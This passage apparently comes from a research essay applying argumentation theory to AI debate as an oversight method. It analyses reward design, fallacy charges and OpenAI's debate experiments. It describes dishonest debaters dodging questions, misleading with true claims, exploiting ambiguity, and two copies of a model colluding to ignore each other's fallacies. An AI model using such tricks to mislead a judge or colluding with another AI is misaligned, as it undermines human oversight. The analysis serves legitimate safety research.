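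Some shifts from one kind of dialogue to another are legitimate. A divorcing couple may begin by bargaining over custody and then start to discuss which of them would look after the children better. Walton considered that an improvement. He held that a shift was legitimate if the new dialogue did not block the goals of the old one and the parties agreed to the change. These tests would identify some misconduct in an AI debate. For example, if Dan offered to stop questioning Ruth's sources in return for her not questioning his, he would be negotiating. If she accepted, the judge would no longer hear either debater's criticism of the other's sources.

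Turner's case shows how difficult the tests are to apply. Walton also cited parliaments as places where the rules of debate can be highly permissive, so Turner may still have been debating, in the way politicians do. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's objection that Walton's types are both norms and descriptions applies here. Walton and Krabbe insisted that their models "are not meant to be descriptive", but Walton supported the idea of shifts with fieldwork on how students could tell, from a change in how people spoke, that a class had moved from academic discussion to personal chat. He also defended threats in negotiation by calling them typical of it. If a move is legitimate because people in that setting usually make it, the theory describes their habits without justifying them.

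Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also doubted that the idea of a shift adds anything. A threat is out of place in a persuasion dialogue whether or not the speaker has begun to negotiate. Worse, someone accused of a fallacy could answer that they were proposing a new kind of dialogue that allowed the move. A debater trained to win would have a strong incentive to learn that defence.

The objection is especially serious for AI debate, which has no settled customs to describe. Its usual practice will be whatever training has rewarded, including any trick that works on the judge. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, offer an answer by treating a type of dialogue as an activity that people recognisably engage in, and asking separately which norms would help participants achieve its main goal. Those norms may differ from the conventions that participants actually follow. In AI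 debate, the protocol sets up the activity, and the appropriate norms are those that would help the judge reach a correct verdict.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser prefer to keep one set of norms for every setting and vary only the criteria for applying them. An appeal to authority that cites a legal code, for instance, has to meet different criteria in a court case than in a political debate. On their view, the rules of critical discussion can apply to an AI debate whether or not it is a critical discussion. This avoids having to classify AI debate, but someone still has to work out what each rule requires of a debater who is addressing a judge and cannot give up.

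### Assigned sides and the ban on conceding

Researchers explicitly tell debaters to try to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) told each debater that its goal was to win "by persuading the Judge that their answer is correct". In their 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues assigned each debater one of two opposing statements and told it, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement."

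Instructing a debater to keep defending its standpoint conflicts with the pragma-dialectical rule that a party whose defence has failed must withdraw its standpoint. A debater that has run out of defences commits a fallacy by obeying that instruction. This will usually be the dishonest debater, but an honest debater that has argued badly could also run out of defences. A judge who enforced the rule strictly would penalise debaters for following their instructions.

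The ban covers only the assigned statement. A debater may still concede a premise, as Dan did when he accepted that the ice cube melts into its own weight of water, and the judge can work out how that affects his case. Another instruction in the same study is more restrictive. Carro and colleagues were concerned that models trained to be truthful would converge on the same position in different words, so they gave each debater a broader claim to argue from and forbade it to assume the opposite, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". On the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, a debater defending the false statement about American policy in the 1970s had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed.

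In a persuasion dialogue, the main way to prove a thesis is to derive it from what the other side accepts. Taken literally, the instruction prevents a debater from doing this when the view it may not assume is the other side's. The debater could not say, "Even if these aircraft did fly, as my opponent holds, the policy was still about research." It also could not grant the opponent's view for the sake of argument to show that the view leads to a contradiction.

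Assigning debaters their sides is easier to defend than forbidding them to concede, because a debater can be committed to a position without believing it. A barrister who thinks her client is guilty can describe the prosecution's case fairly or distort it, and an observer can tell which without knowing what she thinks. The same is true of a debater whose side was chosen by a coin toss.

Belief may still affect how a model argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions. They asked each question five times, counted the most frequent answer as the model's belief, and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer after the rewording. In debates on those questions before an AI judge, every model was more persuasive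 when it defended its own position.

However, when another AI model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not show whether either tendency would help a judge find the truth. It does suggest that a model can argue against its own position without its arguments becoming obviously worse, so a judge should not expect bad arguments to reveal insincerity.

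Letting debaters choose their sides would not make the dispute sincere either. Before some debates, the researchers told the models that the judge leaned against their view. The models then often chose to defend the judge's supposed view. When they were given no description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own.

Krabbe argues that, within the model of a critical discussion, a concluding stage always resolves the original difference of opinion. Debaters who may not concede can never reach such a resolution between themselves. The judge could resolve it instead, by treating a standpoint as lost once its defence has failed, even if its defender keeps arguing. Prakken's scoring works in much this way, since it can show that a player is losing even if that player has not conceded. Irving and colleagues' original proposal allowed something close to resignation, because a debate could end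 when one debater no longer expected to change the judge's mind. Experimenters have a practical reason to forbid conceding, because if the dishonest debater gave up at once, they would not learn whether the judge could have seen through its arguments.

### Who is arguing with whom

Even with those repairs, the rules give different results depending on whom the debaters are arguing with. Suppose Ruth reports what a physics handbook says about floating ice, and the judge has no access to the book. Dan correctly points out that Ruth misquoted the same handbook in two earlier debates, and he argues that nobody should believe her. Is this a fair move?

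If the dialogue is between the two debaters, Ruth and Dan, then Dan's attack on Ruth for an earlier misquotation is probably a fallacy. Dan can open the handbook himself, and if Ruth has misquoted it again, he should say what it actually contains. Her record gives her no reason to change her mind about ice. If Dan means that she is unfit to take part at all, he breaks the rule that parties may not prevent each other from putting forward standpoints. Walton accepted some personal attacks as legitimate, such as pointing out a real conflict between an arguer's commitments. Dan could fairly object if Ruth had called the handbook worthless five minutes earlier, but a misquotation in another debate is not a conflict of that kind.

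Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a system on this reading in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, adapting Prakken's game for free-text debates about British politics. Software classified each sentence as a claim, a challenge, a concession or another type of move, and updated the commitment stores. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own, whereas debaters in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues could not give in. If neither had happened after 40 turns, the debate was a draw. Thirteen students and nine versions of three language models held 192 debates in total.

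Robinson and colleagues then asked 3,234 people to compare excerpts from these debates. Readers ranked all nine AI versions as more persuasive than every human. In the ranking by wins and losses in the game, a student came first, students took five of the top ten places, and the system that readers ranked highest came thirteenth. The two rankings put 38% of the possible pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

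Robinson and colleagues interpret the gap as one between sounding persuasive and arguing well. But winning the game may not require arguing well. Each AI debater judged for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that lost it the debate, so a stubborn model could do well without good arguments. The readers also saw only four turns at a time and compared speakers from different debates. The result is better evidence for the narrower claim that getting an opponent to give in and impressing an onlooker are different skills, so rules designed for the first may not regulate the second.

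Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, go further and remove the onlooker from the scoring. Their algorithm, ArgRank, draws on argumentation theory, including pragma-dialectics, and scores the parties by measuring how much authority each point has in a network of statements. They trained a language model, DebateGPT, to do well on that score. They summarize pragma-dialectics as holding that an argument is valid if an opponent in a structured dialogue has no strategy that would undermine it. This standard differs from the ten rules because it concerns whether a position can survive attack, not whether its defender behaved properly. They acknowledge in a note that failing to refute a claim after a limited search is only partial evidence that no refutation exists.

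Dan's attack looks much better if he and Ruth are each trying to persuade the judge. The judge has to take Ruth's word for what the handbook says, so her reliability is part of her argument. Trustworthiness is one of the critical questions for an appeal to expert opinion, and Dan has the evidence needed to raise it. His attack is a fair reason to doubt the quotation, but not to doubt Ruth's argument that the cube melts into the same weight of water as it displaced, because the judge can follow that argument without trusting her.

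Krabbe and van Laar find a precedent for this kind of exchange in Aristotle, who discussed how an expert might convince people unable to follow a scientific proof. The expert has to start from opinions they already hold. A debater has the same task but usually knows less about the judge's opinions, because a silent judge has no commitment store, or record of what they accept. If Ruth and Dan both take it for granted that the water is fresh, the rule about starting points lets either of them rely on it, even though the judge never agreed to it. Nobody can check whether a premise begs the question against the judge, either, without a record of what the judge accepts. A designer could fill this gap by asking judges to state what they accept as the debate proceeds. This would take more of their time but is feasible, since judges already question a lone AI adviser in the format that researchers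 often compare with debate.

**The debate as an instrument of the judge's inquiry.** Proponents of AI debate tend to describe its purpose in terms that suit this reading. UK AISI presents it as a way to use one superhuman AI system to scrutinise another. For Li and colleagues, the wider aim is to "augment human abilities to provide accurate training supervision". The goal is for the judge to reach the right answer, and the quarrel between Ruth and Dan is a means to that end.

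Aristotle thought that raising difficulties on both sides of a question makes it easier to see what is true and what is false. In Walton's terms, a dialogue is embedded in an earlier one when shifting to it serves the earlier one's purposes. A contest between two debaters can therefore be embedded in a cooperative inquiry as long as it helps the inquiry. This also explains assigned sides, and to some extent the ban on conceding, since they ensure that somebody makes the best case for each answer.

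On this reading, Dan's accusation is relevant, but it also counts against him. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, both debaters were copies of one model. If Ruth and Dan are copies, her misquotations are also evidence about how he treats handbooks. If she was defending wrong answers in those earlier debates, the misquotations may only show what the model does when it has to defend a wrong answer. So Dan has told the judge something true and useful, but it gives little reason to prefer his answer. His fault is leaving this context out, and none of the ten rules plainly requires him to mention it.

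Walton's rules for an inquiry would not solve this. He described the participants as neutral investigators who use only premises they have already established and do not expect to retract anything. A judge who applied that standard would exclude Dan's accusation until somebody had checked the earlier debates, but would also have to exclude most of what either debater said about the ice.

The most plausible reading is still that an AI debate is an inquiry by the judge, because only that reading gives the debate the same goal as the people running it. Each rule then has to be justified again by whether it helps the judge, and many would pass that test. A judge cannot weigh Ruth's case if Dan has misstated it, and ambiguous wording confuses an outsider at least as much as an opponent. The duty to withdraw a failed standpoint would become the judge's duty to disregard it. Some new rules might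 be necessary, such as one requiring debaters to disclose facts that count against both of them. An AI debate therefore has a goal from which rules follow, but they are not exactly the textbook rules.

Another way to improve the fit is to change the dialogue. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should stop trying to persuade people and instead make the moves of a critical discussion with them, such as expressing doubt, rebutting arguments and offering alternatives. They sketch a prompt in which a single model plays four "parrots". The Socratic parrot questions starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts, the Eclectic parrot suggests other perspectives, and the Aristotelian parrot criticises reasoning and points out fallacies. They tried the prompt on three models with a user who wanted to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone.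 When the user mentioned that all their friends had one, the Aristotelian parrot played by Claude 3.7 identified an appeal to popularity. Llama 3.1 used only two of the four parrots.

These were sample conversations, and Musi and colleagues did not measure whether they improved anyone's reasoning. But the design removes the third-party problem, because the person who has to be convinced takes part in the discussion, can answer back and decides when it ends. It also gives up the competition that AI debate relies on, because a parrot gets no reward for exposing another parrot's mistake, while Ruth's reward depends on finding Dan's.

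## Blocking, charging and penalising a violation

A rule against fallacies could resemble either the rules of chess or advice on how to play it well. In chess, an illegal move, such as moving a rook diagonally, is taken back and the game continues, whereas a legal but poor move, such as giving away the queen for nothing, stands. If the rule against fallacies defines the game, no debater can make a move that breaks it. But if it only describes good play, a debater can break it whenever that seems advantageous, and someone has to notice and respond.

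### Illegal moves and poor ones

Hintikka (1987), in *The Fallacy of Fallacies*, traced both kinds of fault to Aristotle. On his reading, most of Aristotle's fallacies were mistakes in the questioning games that students played in Plato's Academy, not faulty inferences. In these games, an Inquirer tried to settle a big question by asking an Answerer a series of small ones. Begging the question originally meant breaking a rule by asking for the answer to the big question outright, which would have ended the game in one move. Aristotle's list also included "babbling", in which every step is legal but the questioning makes no progress because it goes round in a loop. For instance, an Inquirer might define desire as the desire for pleasure and then have to define desire again.

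Hintikka suggested handling both faults by charging for bad moves instead of forbidding them. An Inquirer who wanted to ask a loaded question could "buy" its unproven assumption for a large fee. Under this scheme, he wrote, "there will no longer be any crimes left, only mistakes." Charging suits AI debate because training already works through rewards, and a debater with a good reason to break a rule could accept the charge and continue. But Hintikka warned that game theory assigns definite values only to whole strategies, not to single moves. A fixed charge for ignoring a question would treat Dan the same whether he answers it in his next turn, which does little harm, or ignores it to run out the clock, which may ruin the debate.

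The size of the penalty should also depend on the kind of rule broken. *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) distinguishes three kinds. Violating a rule of critical discussion is a fallacy. Norms of optimality separate better reasonable moves from worse ones, and institutional norms, such as a word limit, belong to a particular setting. Choosing a weak argument when a stronger one is available falls short of optimality, and losing the debate is probably penalty enough.

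### Making the move impossible

Software can enforce a defining rule by giving players no way to break it. In *A Critical Discussion Game for Prohibiting Fallacies*, Visser, Budzynska and Reed (2017) built the first executable version of the pragma-dialectical critical discussion, which two people can play online. They based it on a considerably simplified version of the theory's fifteen technical rules, which the ten rules for a critical discussion summarise for practical use.

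In their example, a protagonist defends the standpoint that Britain should disarm. The players have already agreed on three starting points, including that promoting non-proliferation is good. The protagonist must open with a move of the form "My reason for p is q", where p is the standpoint. The antagonist can accept the argument, doubt q, or doubt that q supports p. If the antagonist doubts q, the protagonist can check whether it is among the agreed starting points. If the antagonist doubts that q supports p, the protagonist can call on an outside procedure to test the inference. The game ends when the antagonist accepts the standpoint or the protagonist retracts it.

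These few moves are enough to exclude several fallacies.

| Fallacy | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Defending a different claim | The opening argument must support the exact standpoint, so the protagonist cannot switch to "Britain could disarm". |
| Begging the question | The reason may not be the standpoint itself. |
| Threatening a critic into silence | The antagonist can always doubt both the reason and its link to the standpoint. |
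| Denying an unexpressed premise | The link between reason and standpoint goes on the record, and an antagonist who accepts the argument accepts the link too. |
| Treating a failed defence as proof of the opposite | The game stops when the protagonist retracts, before anyone can take on the opposite claim. |

The rule against begging the question is weaker than it looks, because software that compares only wording would still miss Dan's reworded premise about the surface. Visser and colleagues' example of the fallacy has the same form: we should go on vacation to Poznań because our holiday destination should be Poznań. Even a simple rule is easy to get wrong in code. According to the text, the protagonist starts committed to the standpoint and the antagonist does not, but the printed listing puts "Britain should disarm" in the antagonist's store.

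Other rules are missing altogether. The game does not cover argumentation schemes, so it cannot exclude hasty generalisation, false analogy or an appeal to popularity. It also leaves out the straw man and evasion of the burden of proof, because the antagonist may only express doubt, not defend an opposing view. This is a serious omission for AI debate, where both sides have an answer to defend. Visser and colleagues point out that a complicated disagreement breaks down into simple ones, so Ruth and Dan could play two games, one about each answer. Somebody would still have to check that the claim Dan attacked in one game was the claim Ruth was defending in the other.

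Visser and colleagues expect to add some of these rules later. They see strategic manoeuvring as a harder problem, because moves lie on a continuum from reasonable to fallacious and a program that blocks moves needs a cutoff. Software can reliably enforce rules about the order and form of moves, but rules about what a move means require interpretation, which can be wrong. When it is wrong, blocking is the harshest remedy, because an honest debater whose argument never appears cannot explain it to the judge.

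### Marking a move and letting it stand

An automatic check can instead attach a warning to a move and let the judge decide how to treat it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used such a check in debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters, not the judge, could read. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched a passage in the story, and as unverified otherwise. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. A debater who miscopied a word would lose the verified mark but could still make the argument.

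In an early success for AI debate, human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These results are for the whole protocol, with the models of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, human judges were correct in 78% of cases and AI judges in 54%. The advisers also had the quotation tool, so the tool alone cannot explain why debate did better.

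With access to the book, such a tool would have settled the quarrel over Ruth's physics handbook, and Dan would not have needed to bring up her earlier misquotations. But it can confirm only that the quoted words appear in the source. It would mark a glaciologist's sentence about ice sheets on land as verified even if Dan used the sentence to support a claim about an ice cube in a glass. The tool also needs a fixed text to compare against, and many disputes have none.

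### Who has to prove a fallacy charge

When software cannot decide whether a debater has broken a rule, the opponent can accuse them of it by bringing a fallacy charge. The charge is an argument about an argument, which *Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments* (2006) calls a meta-argument. The dispute it starts is a dialogue about a dialogue, which Krabbe (2002), in *Metadialogues*, calls a metadialogue. He finds an early example in Plato. Protagoras has given a speech instead of an answer, and when Socrates asks him to be brief, he asks whose idea of the right length they will use. A word limit fixed in advance would have prevented this dispute. Instead, Socrates threatens to leave, and after some bargaining they agree to take turns asking the questions, with the audience as umpire.

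Krabbe proposed rules for such disputes. The accuser must prove that the move was not permissible, and the accused only has to resist the proof. Both are bound by what they have already agreed about how to argue. If Ruth proves her charge, Dan must withdraw the move and pay the costs of the metadialogue, but he may make another move in its place. If she fails, the move stands, and she must pay the costs and return to the subject of ice.

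Placing the burden of proof on the accuser protects innocent debaters, but it also means that some true charges will fail. Ruth could easily prove Dan's straw man by pointing to her commitment store, but a charge of invalid reasoning is surprisingly hard to prove. Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, observes that people accused of a formal fallacy have many ways to escape the charge. Suppose Dan argues that if the level rises, there is more liquid in the glass; there is more liquid; so the level rises. Ruth charges him with invalid reasoning. Dan replies that he meant "if and only if", which makes the argument valid. His premise is now false, since melting adds liquid without raising the level, but a false premise is a matter for the debate about ice. Krabbe's rules might well penalise Ruth for a charge that was fair when she made it.

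Ruth would often do better to make an ordinary objection. If Dan generalises from three glasses of iced water, she can say that the glasses were packed with ice to the bottom, which answers his argument without accusing him of anything. Krabbe's framework allows this, since it can keep disputes about meaning, validity and critical questions in the main discussion and reserve "fallacy" for moves that should never have occurred. An objection that a case is too sensitive to errors in its parts would also belong in the main discussion, because it alleges no misconduct.

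Even an ordinary objection carries some obligations. Van Laar and Krabbe imagine Bruce telling Wilma that a test tube contains no living organism, because it contains no phosphorus. "Are you sure?" she asks, and he asks why she doubts it. They argue that Bruce is not dodging the burden of proof, and that Wilma should give her reason if she has one. She might mention a further test for phosphorus, or the possibility that some microbes can use arsenic instead. Her answer would show Bruce what he has to prove. Van Laar and Krabbe suggest this as a way to make a critical discussion less competitive, which a debater trained to win has little reason to want. A judge should still want it, because a doubt that comes with a reason is far more informative than a bare "why?", which takes the debater no effort. A fallacy charge should meet at least the same standard, by identifying the move, the rule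 and the evidence.

### How charges can obstruct a debate

Charges can do as much damage as the fallacies they are meant to stop. A debater can object to trivial faults to use up the opponent's turns, or accuse the opponent of bringing an improper charge, which starts a metadialogue about the metadialogue. Krabbe's loser-pays rule discourages both tactics, but a player about to lose at one level could escape by moving to the next. He advises anyone who meets such an opponent to abandon the dialogue. He thought a fixed limit on the number of levels might work for machines, but for people it had "a ring of dogmatism". In AI debate the debaters are machines, so a designer could allow one charge and one reply and then have the judge rule, though a mistaken ruling would be final. OpenAI's debate experiments also had to allow for objections and debate about the debate.

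Mackenzie's formal systems from around 1980, as Krabbe describes them, avoid argument over whether a move was illegal. When one player makes an illegal move, the other must respond with what amounts to a fallacy charge, and the illegal move is then removed. A player who doesn't make the charge also breaks a rule. This works if both players can always recognise an illegal move, but in an AI debate, Ruth would break a rule by overlooking one of Dan's fallacies.

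According to Innocenti (2020), in *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser objected that Krabbe's idea of costs does not solve the problem "in any theoretically motivated way". Innocenti defends the idea by showing that people already impose such costs. Her example is a 2014 essay by the Kenyan writer Brenda Wambui, who demanded that people stop interrupting discussions of sexism with "not all men". Anyone who kept interrupting risked public resentment, and Wambui risked the same if readers thought she had gone too far. But Innocenti acknowledges that even the winner of a metadialogue bears a cost, because the original discussion has stalled. Resentment will not deter an AI debater that responds only to reward, so in AI debate the cost has to be a reduction in that reward.

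### When the judge discounts a move

A judge who recognises a fallacy can give it no weight. This is the mildest response, since a debater who has made one bad argument for a correct answer can still win with their other arguments. It also affects the rewards only through the verdict, so the game stays zero-sum.

If the judge only ignores the straw men it catches, a debater loses almost nothing by trying one. Suppose the winner of a debate receives +1 and the loser −1, and that a straw man raises Dan's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the judge misses it. Since winning is worth 2 more than losing, each missed straw man gains him 0.2 on average. If the judge catches and ignores half of them, each attempt still gains him 0.1 on average. Adding a penalty of 0.3 for each one caught changes that average to 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so Dan does better by not using them. With these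 numbers, the penalty works as long as the judge catches more than two in five.

### Where the fine goes

Krabbe does not say who should receive the costs. It makes no difference to Dan, but it matters a great deal to Ruth.

| Verdict after Dan breaks a rule | Dan's fine goes to nobody | Dan's fine goes to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth wins | Ruth +1, Dan −1.3, total −0.3 | Ruth +1.3, Dan −1.3, total 0 |
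| Dan wins | Ruth −1, Dan +0.7, total −0.3 | Ruth −0.7, Dan +0.7, total 0 |

If the fine goes to nobody, the two rewards no longer add up to zero. Suppose that bringing the charge takes up words Ruth needs for her own case and lowers her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which reduces her expected reward by 0.2. She gains nothing from Dan's fine, so she should let the violation pass unless exposing it would also help her with the judge. If the fine goes to her, she should bring the charge whenever her chance of proving it is above two thirds, because 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. If she must also give Dan 0.3 when a charge fails, that chance needs to be at least five sixths.

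A fine that goes to no one also gives the debaters a reason to collude. Suppose each has broken a rule, each can prove the other's violation, and the charges would not affect the verdict. Each debater loses 0.3 if both bring charges and nothing if neither does, and neither could gain by bringing a charge alone. Two copies of one model might well learn to ignore each other's fallacies. Giving the fine to the opponent undoes this arrangement, because either debater could then gain 0.3 by bringing a charge alone.

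Rewarding the opponent for upheld charges gives it a reason to bring any charge the judge might believe, even a false one. A judge who cannot tell true charges from false ones will reward both. A larger penalty for failed charges would reduce the number of false ones, but it would also deter true charges that are hard to prove.

### Whether the rewards must add up to zero

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík warns that well-meant changes to the rewards could ruin debate. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

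Suppose the debater has an even chance of winning if it stays silent, so its expected reward is 0. If it mentions the flaw, the judge ends up confused one time in ten, and otherwise the debater wins 55% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0, its expected reward is 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09, and it should mention the flaw. If the designer instead gives both sides −1 when the judge is confused, its expected reward is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, and it should stay silent. With the same risk of confusion and the same five-point gain in the chance of winning, the joint penalty silences any debater whose chance of winning is already above 45%, and if debate is working, that will usually be the honest debater.

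This is a strong argument against penalties that a debater can avoid by keeping quiet about the opponent's errors. It does not show that every departure from zero-sum rewards is dangerous. If software automatically fines Dan 0.3 for each false quotation, a fine brings the debaters' combined reward below zero, but Ruth cannot spare him the fine by staying silent and has nothing to gain from trying. In a long debate, she has some influence over the fines because her questions affect what he needs to quote. Even so, a designer could reasonably give automatic fines to neither debater, and award a fine to the opponent only when the opponent has to bring the charge.

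Zero-sum rewards also don't guarantee that the debaters will oppose each other. In the discussion of his post, Kovařík conceded that two enemies can cooperate if they disagree about the facts, as when one eats what he thinks is chocolate and the other gladly lets him because he thinks it is poison. Ruth and Dan could both prefer a long dispute over a charge to a debate about ice, if each expected to win the dispute. Kovařík assumed that the debaters would be copies of one model, which would mostly agree about who was likely to win.

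Abram Demski reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In his version, the judge assesses each reply as it arrives. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing refutation, gets nothing for conceding, and loses 2 points if their argument is refuted. The scoring is deliberately not zero-sum. Suppose a beaten debater has a dishonest reply that will convince the judge until the opponent exposes it, and the debate has a probability p of ending before that happens. If a refuted debater lost only 1 point, the reply would score 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so lying would always beat conceding. With a loss of 2 points, it scores 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is worse than conceding when p is below 1/2.

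But the same penalty also discourages honest criticism, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in reply. Suppose that Dan opens with a lie. Ruth can earn 1 point by refuting it, but with probability r, Dan will then convince the judge with another lie, and she will lose 2 points. Her expected gain from refuting him is 1 − 2r, so she should concede if r is more than one half. If she would lose only 1 point, she should speak up whatever the risk. Demski accepted that keeping r below one half in every case was "a pretty high bar", and later added a note admitting that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring.

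Demski's proposal has one advantage over zero-sum debate. It aims for both debaters to be honest, so a designer who could detect lies inside a model could penalise them directly. In zero-sum debate, penalising lies might stop training altogether, because one side is supposed to defend a wrong answer. Penalising violations of the rules of dialogue avoids that problem, since a debater can defend a wrong answer without misrepresenting anyone or dodging a question. But Shah identified a limit on any system of penalties or points. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that will convince the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy.

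## Evasion, ambiguity and repetition in the OpenAI debate experiments

Whether a bad argument always has a convincing reply is partly an empirical question, and people can investigate it by debating each other and trying hard to win with the wrong answer. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI did this in 2019 and 2020. They repeatedly held debates, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, and changed the rules to defeat each one. Because they worked by trial and error rather than from a list of fallacies, their rules are a useful test of fallacy theory. If the theory is a good guide to AI debate, it should have predicted the problems they found, and perhaps how to solve them.

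### Expert debaters and a lay judge

The debaters were people who understood the question well, standing in for very capable AI systems. The honest debater defended the correct answer and told the truth throughout, so "honest" here refers to both the side and the conduct. The dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer. The team's goal was that judges who knew much less than the debaters would pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

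The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, as in Ruth and Dan's dispute, because the air adds almost no weight. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

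The 90% target replaced a more conventional plan. At first, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team meant to compare the accuracy of online crowdworkers' verdicts with the judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The crowdworkers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team concluded that a small statistical advantage for honesty was not worth measuring yet, and that it needed rules that put dishonest answers at an obvious disadvantage.

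The published accounts give no rate of correct verdicts, so it is unclear how close the team came to its target. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited outsiders to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, before judges who had five minutes to assess the final round. By then, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had repaired several weaknesses in the rules but had found no fix for obfuscated arguments. Barnes later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The evidence for each new rule is therefore a handful of debates and an argument about incentives, which is enough to show that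 a trick exists but is much weaker evidence that a remedy works.

### Dodging a question

In the early free-text debates, the dishonest debater often avoided answering questions without consequence. In one debate about a floating iceberg, debater A asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. Debater B, who was defending the wrong answer, asked what A meant by "varying", and then asked A to explain why two cases with different densities had the same answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, B understood the question and was stalling. Judges lost track of which questions were unanswered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

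A party who refuses to defend a position when asked breaks the second rule of pragma-dialectics. It is hard to tell from the transcript whether B did this, because someone who was honestly confused would have said much the same, and a counter-question can be a reasonable response to a vague challenge. A judge would need to know some physics to see that A's question was clear enough to answer.

The team's remedy was to divide the debate into structured rounds in which dodging was not an available move. In each round of the 2019 version:

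1. Both debaters state their positions at the same time, each supported by two to four claims. A position and its supporting claims may take up no more than 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater then has another 250 characters for objections to the other's argument.
3. For every objection, the other debater must either concede it, in which case it becomes part of their own argument, or challenge it.
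4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which.

The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate. The judge may use earlier rounds for context, but the final dispute should be narrow enough for a lay person to settle.

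Both debaters move at the same time because the first speaker could otherwise choose how the problem is framed. When a dishonest debater spoke first, they often broke the problem down in an unhelpful way and filled in the pieces with true statements. The honest debater then spent the whole debate attacking that framework and never presented their own case.

Ignoring a challenge counts against Dan, as it does in Prakken's scoring, but giving an empty reason is less likely to help him here. The disputed point can become the subject of a whole round, in which he must defend it against further objections.

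Debaters who must either concede or challenge an objection can still choose strategically rather than sincerely. For a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning, even a weak objection is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if that offers a better chance of winning than conceding. The judge therefore cannot treat a concession as an admission, and Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their own instructions for interpreting concessions were wrong.

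The judge was also given a more drastic instruction, to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. If so, a debater caught in a lie should lose, and anything both debaters accept must be true. Looking for evidence of a lie is much easier than weighing two long arguments about icebergs. But under this instruction any exposed lie loses the debate, however small it is. The team worried that a model in training, which starts out somewhat dishonest on both sides, would get no reward for becoming slightly more honest.

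### True claims with a false upshot

Narrowing each round to a single claim let the dishonest debater mislead with claims that were each true. Suppose Dan argues that part of the ice cube sits above the surface, that this part turns into water as it melts, and that this water takes up room in the glass. Each claim is true, so Ruth will lose if she contests any of them. But together they suggest that the water level rises, because they leave out that the part below the surface shrinks as it melts, by exactly enough to make room for the water from above.

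Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a "meta-debate" question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. Ruth can now choose to pursue that question and use the next round to explain about the shrinking ice.

In the meta-debate, Ruth says only that Dan's reasons do not support his answer. She doesn't accuse him of breaking a rule, so despite its name, the meta-debate is not what Krabbe called a metadialogue. It is much closer to a move in the game built by Visser and colleagues, where the antagonist may accept a reason and still doubt its link to the standpoint. In pragma-dialectics, the corresponding rules are those on validity and argument schemes.

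Barnes also suggested to Filan that the debaters could dispute whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive strategy, which would be a metadialogue. Krabbe had left open in *Metadialogues* whether a dialogue about a persuasion dialogue must itself be a persuasion dialogue. In Barnes's suggestion, the metadialogue would be another debate of the same kind before the same sort of judge, so a debater could defend a dubious strategy by using one. Barnes's other ideas included employing monitors to look out for anything suspicious and banning some kinds of rhetoric.

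### Five primes between 0 and 10

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. A dishonest debater can use a phrase with two meanings, one that makes a claim true and another that makes the claim support the answer. The debater adopts the first meaning when the opponent attacks the claim and the second when the opponent attacks the inference. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold position but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

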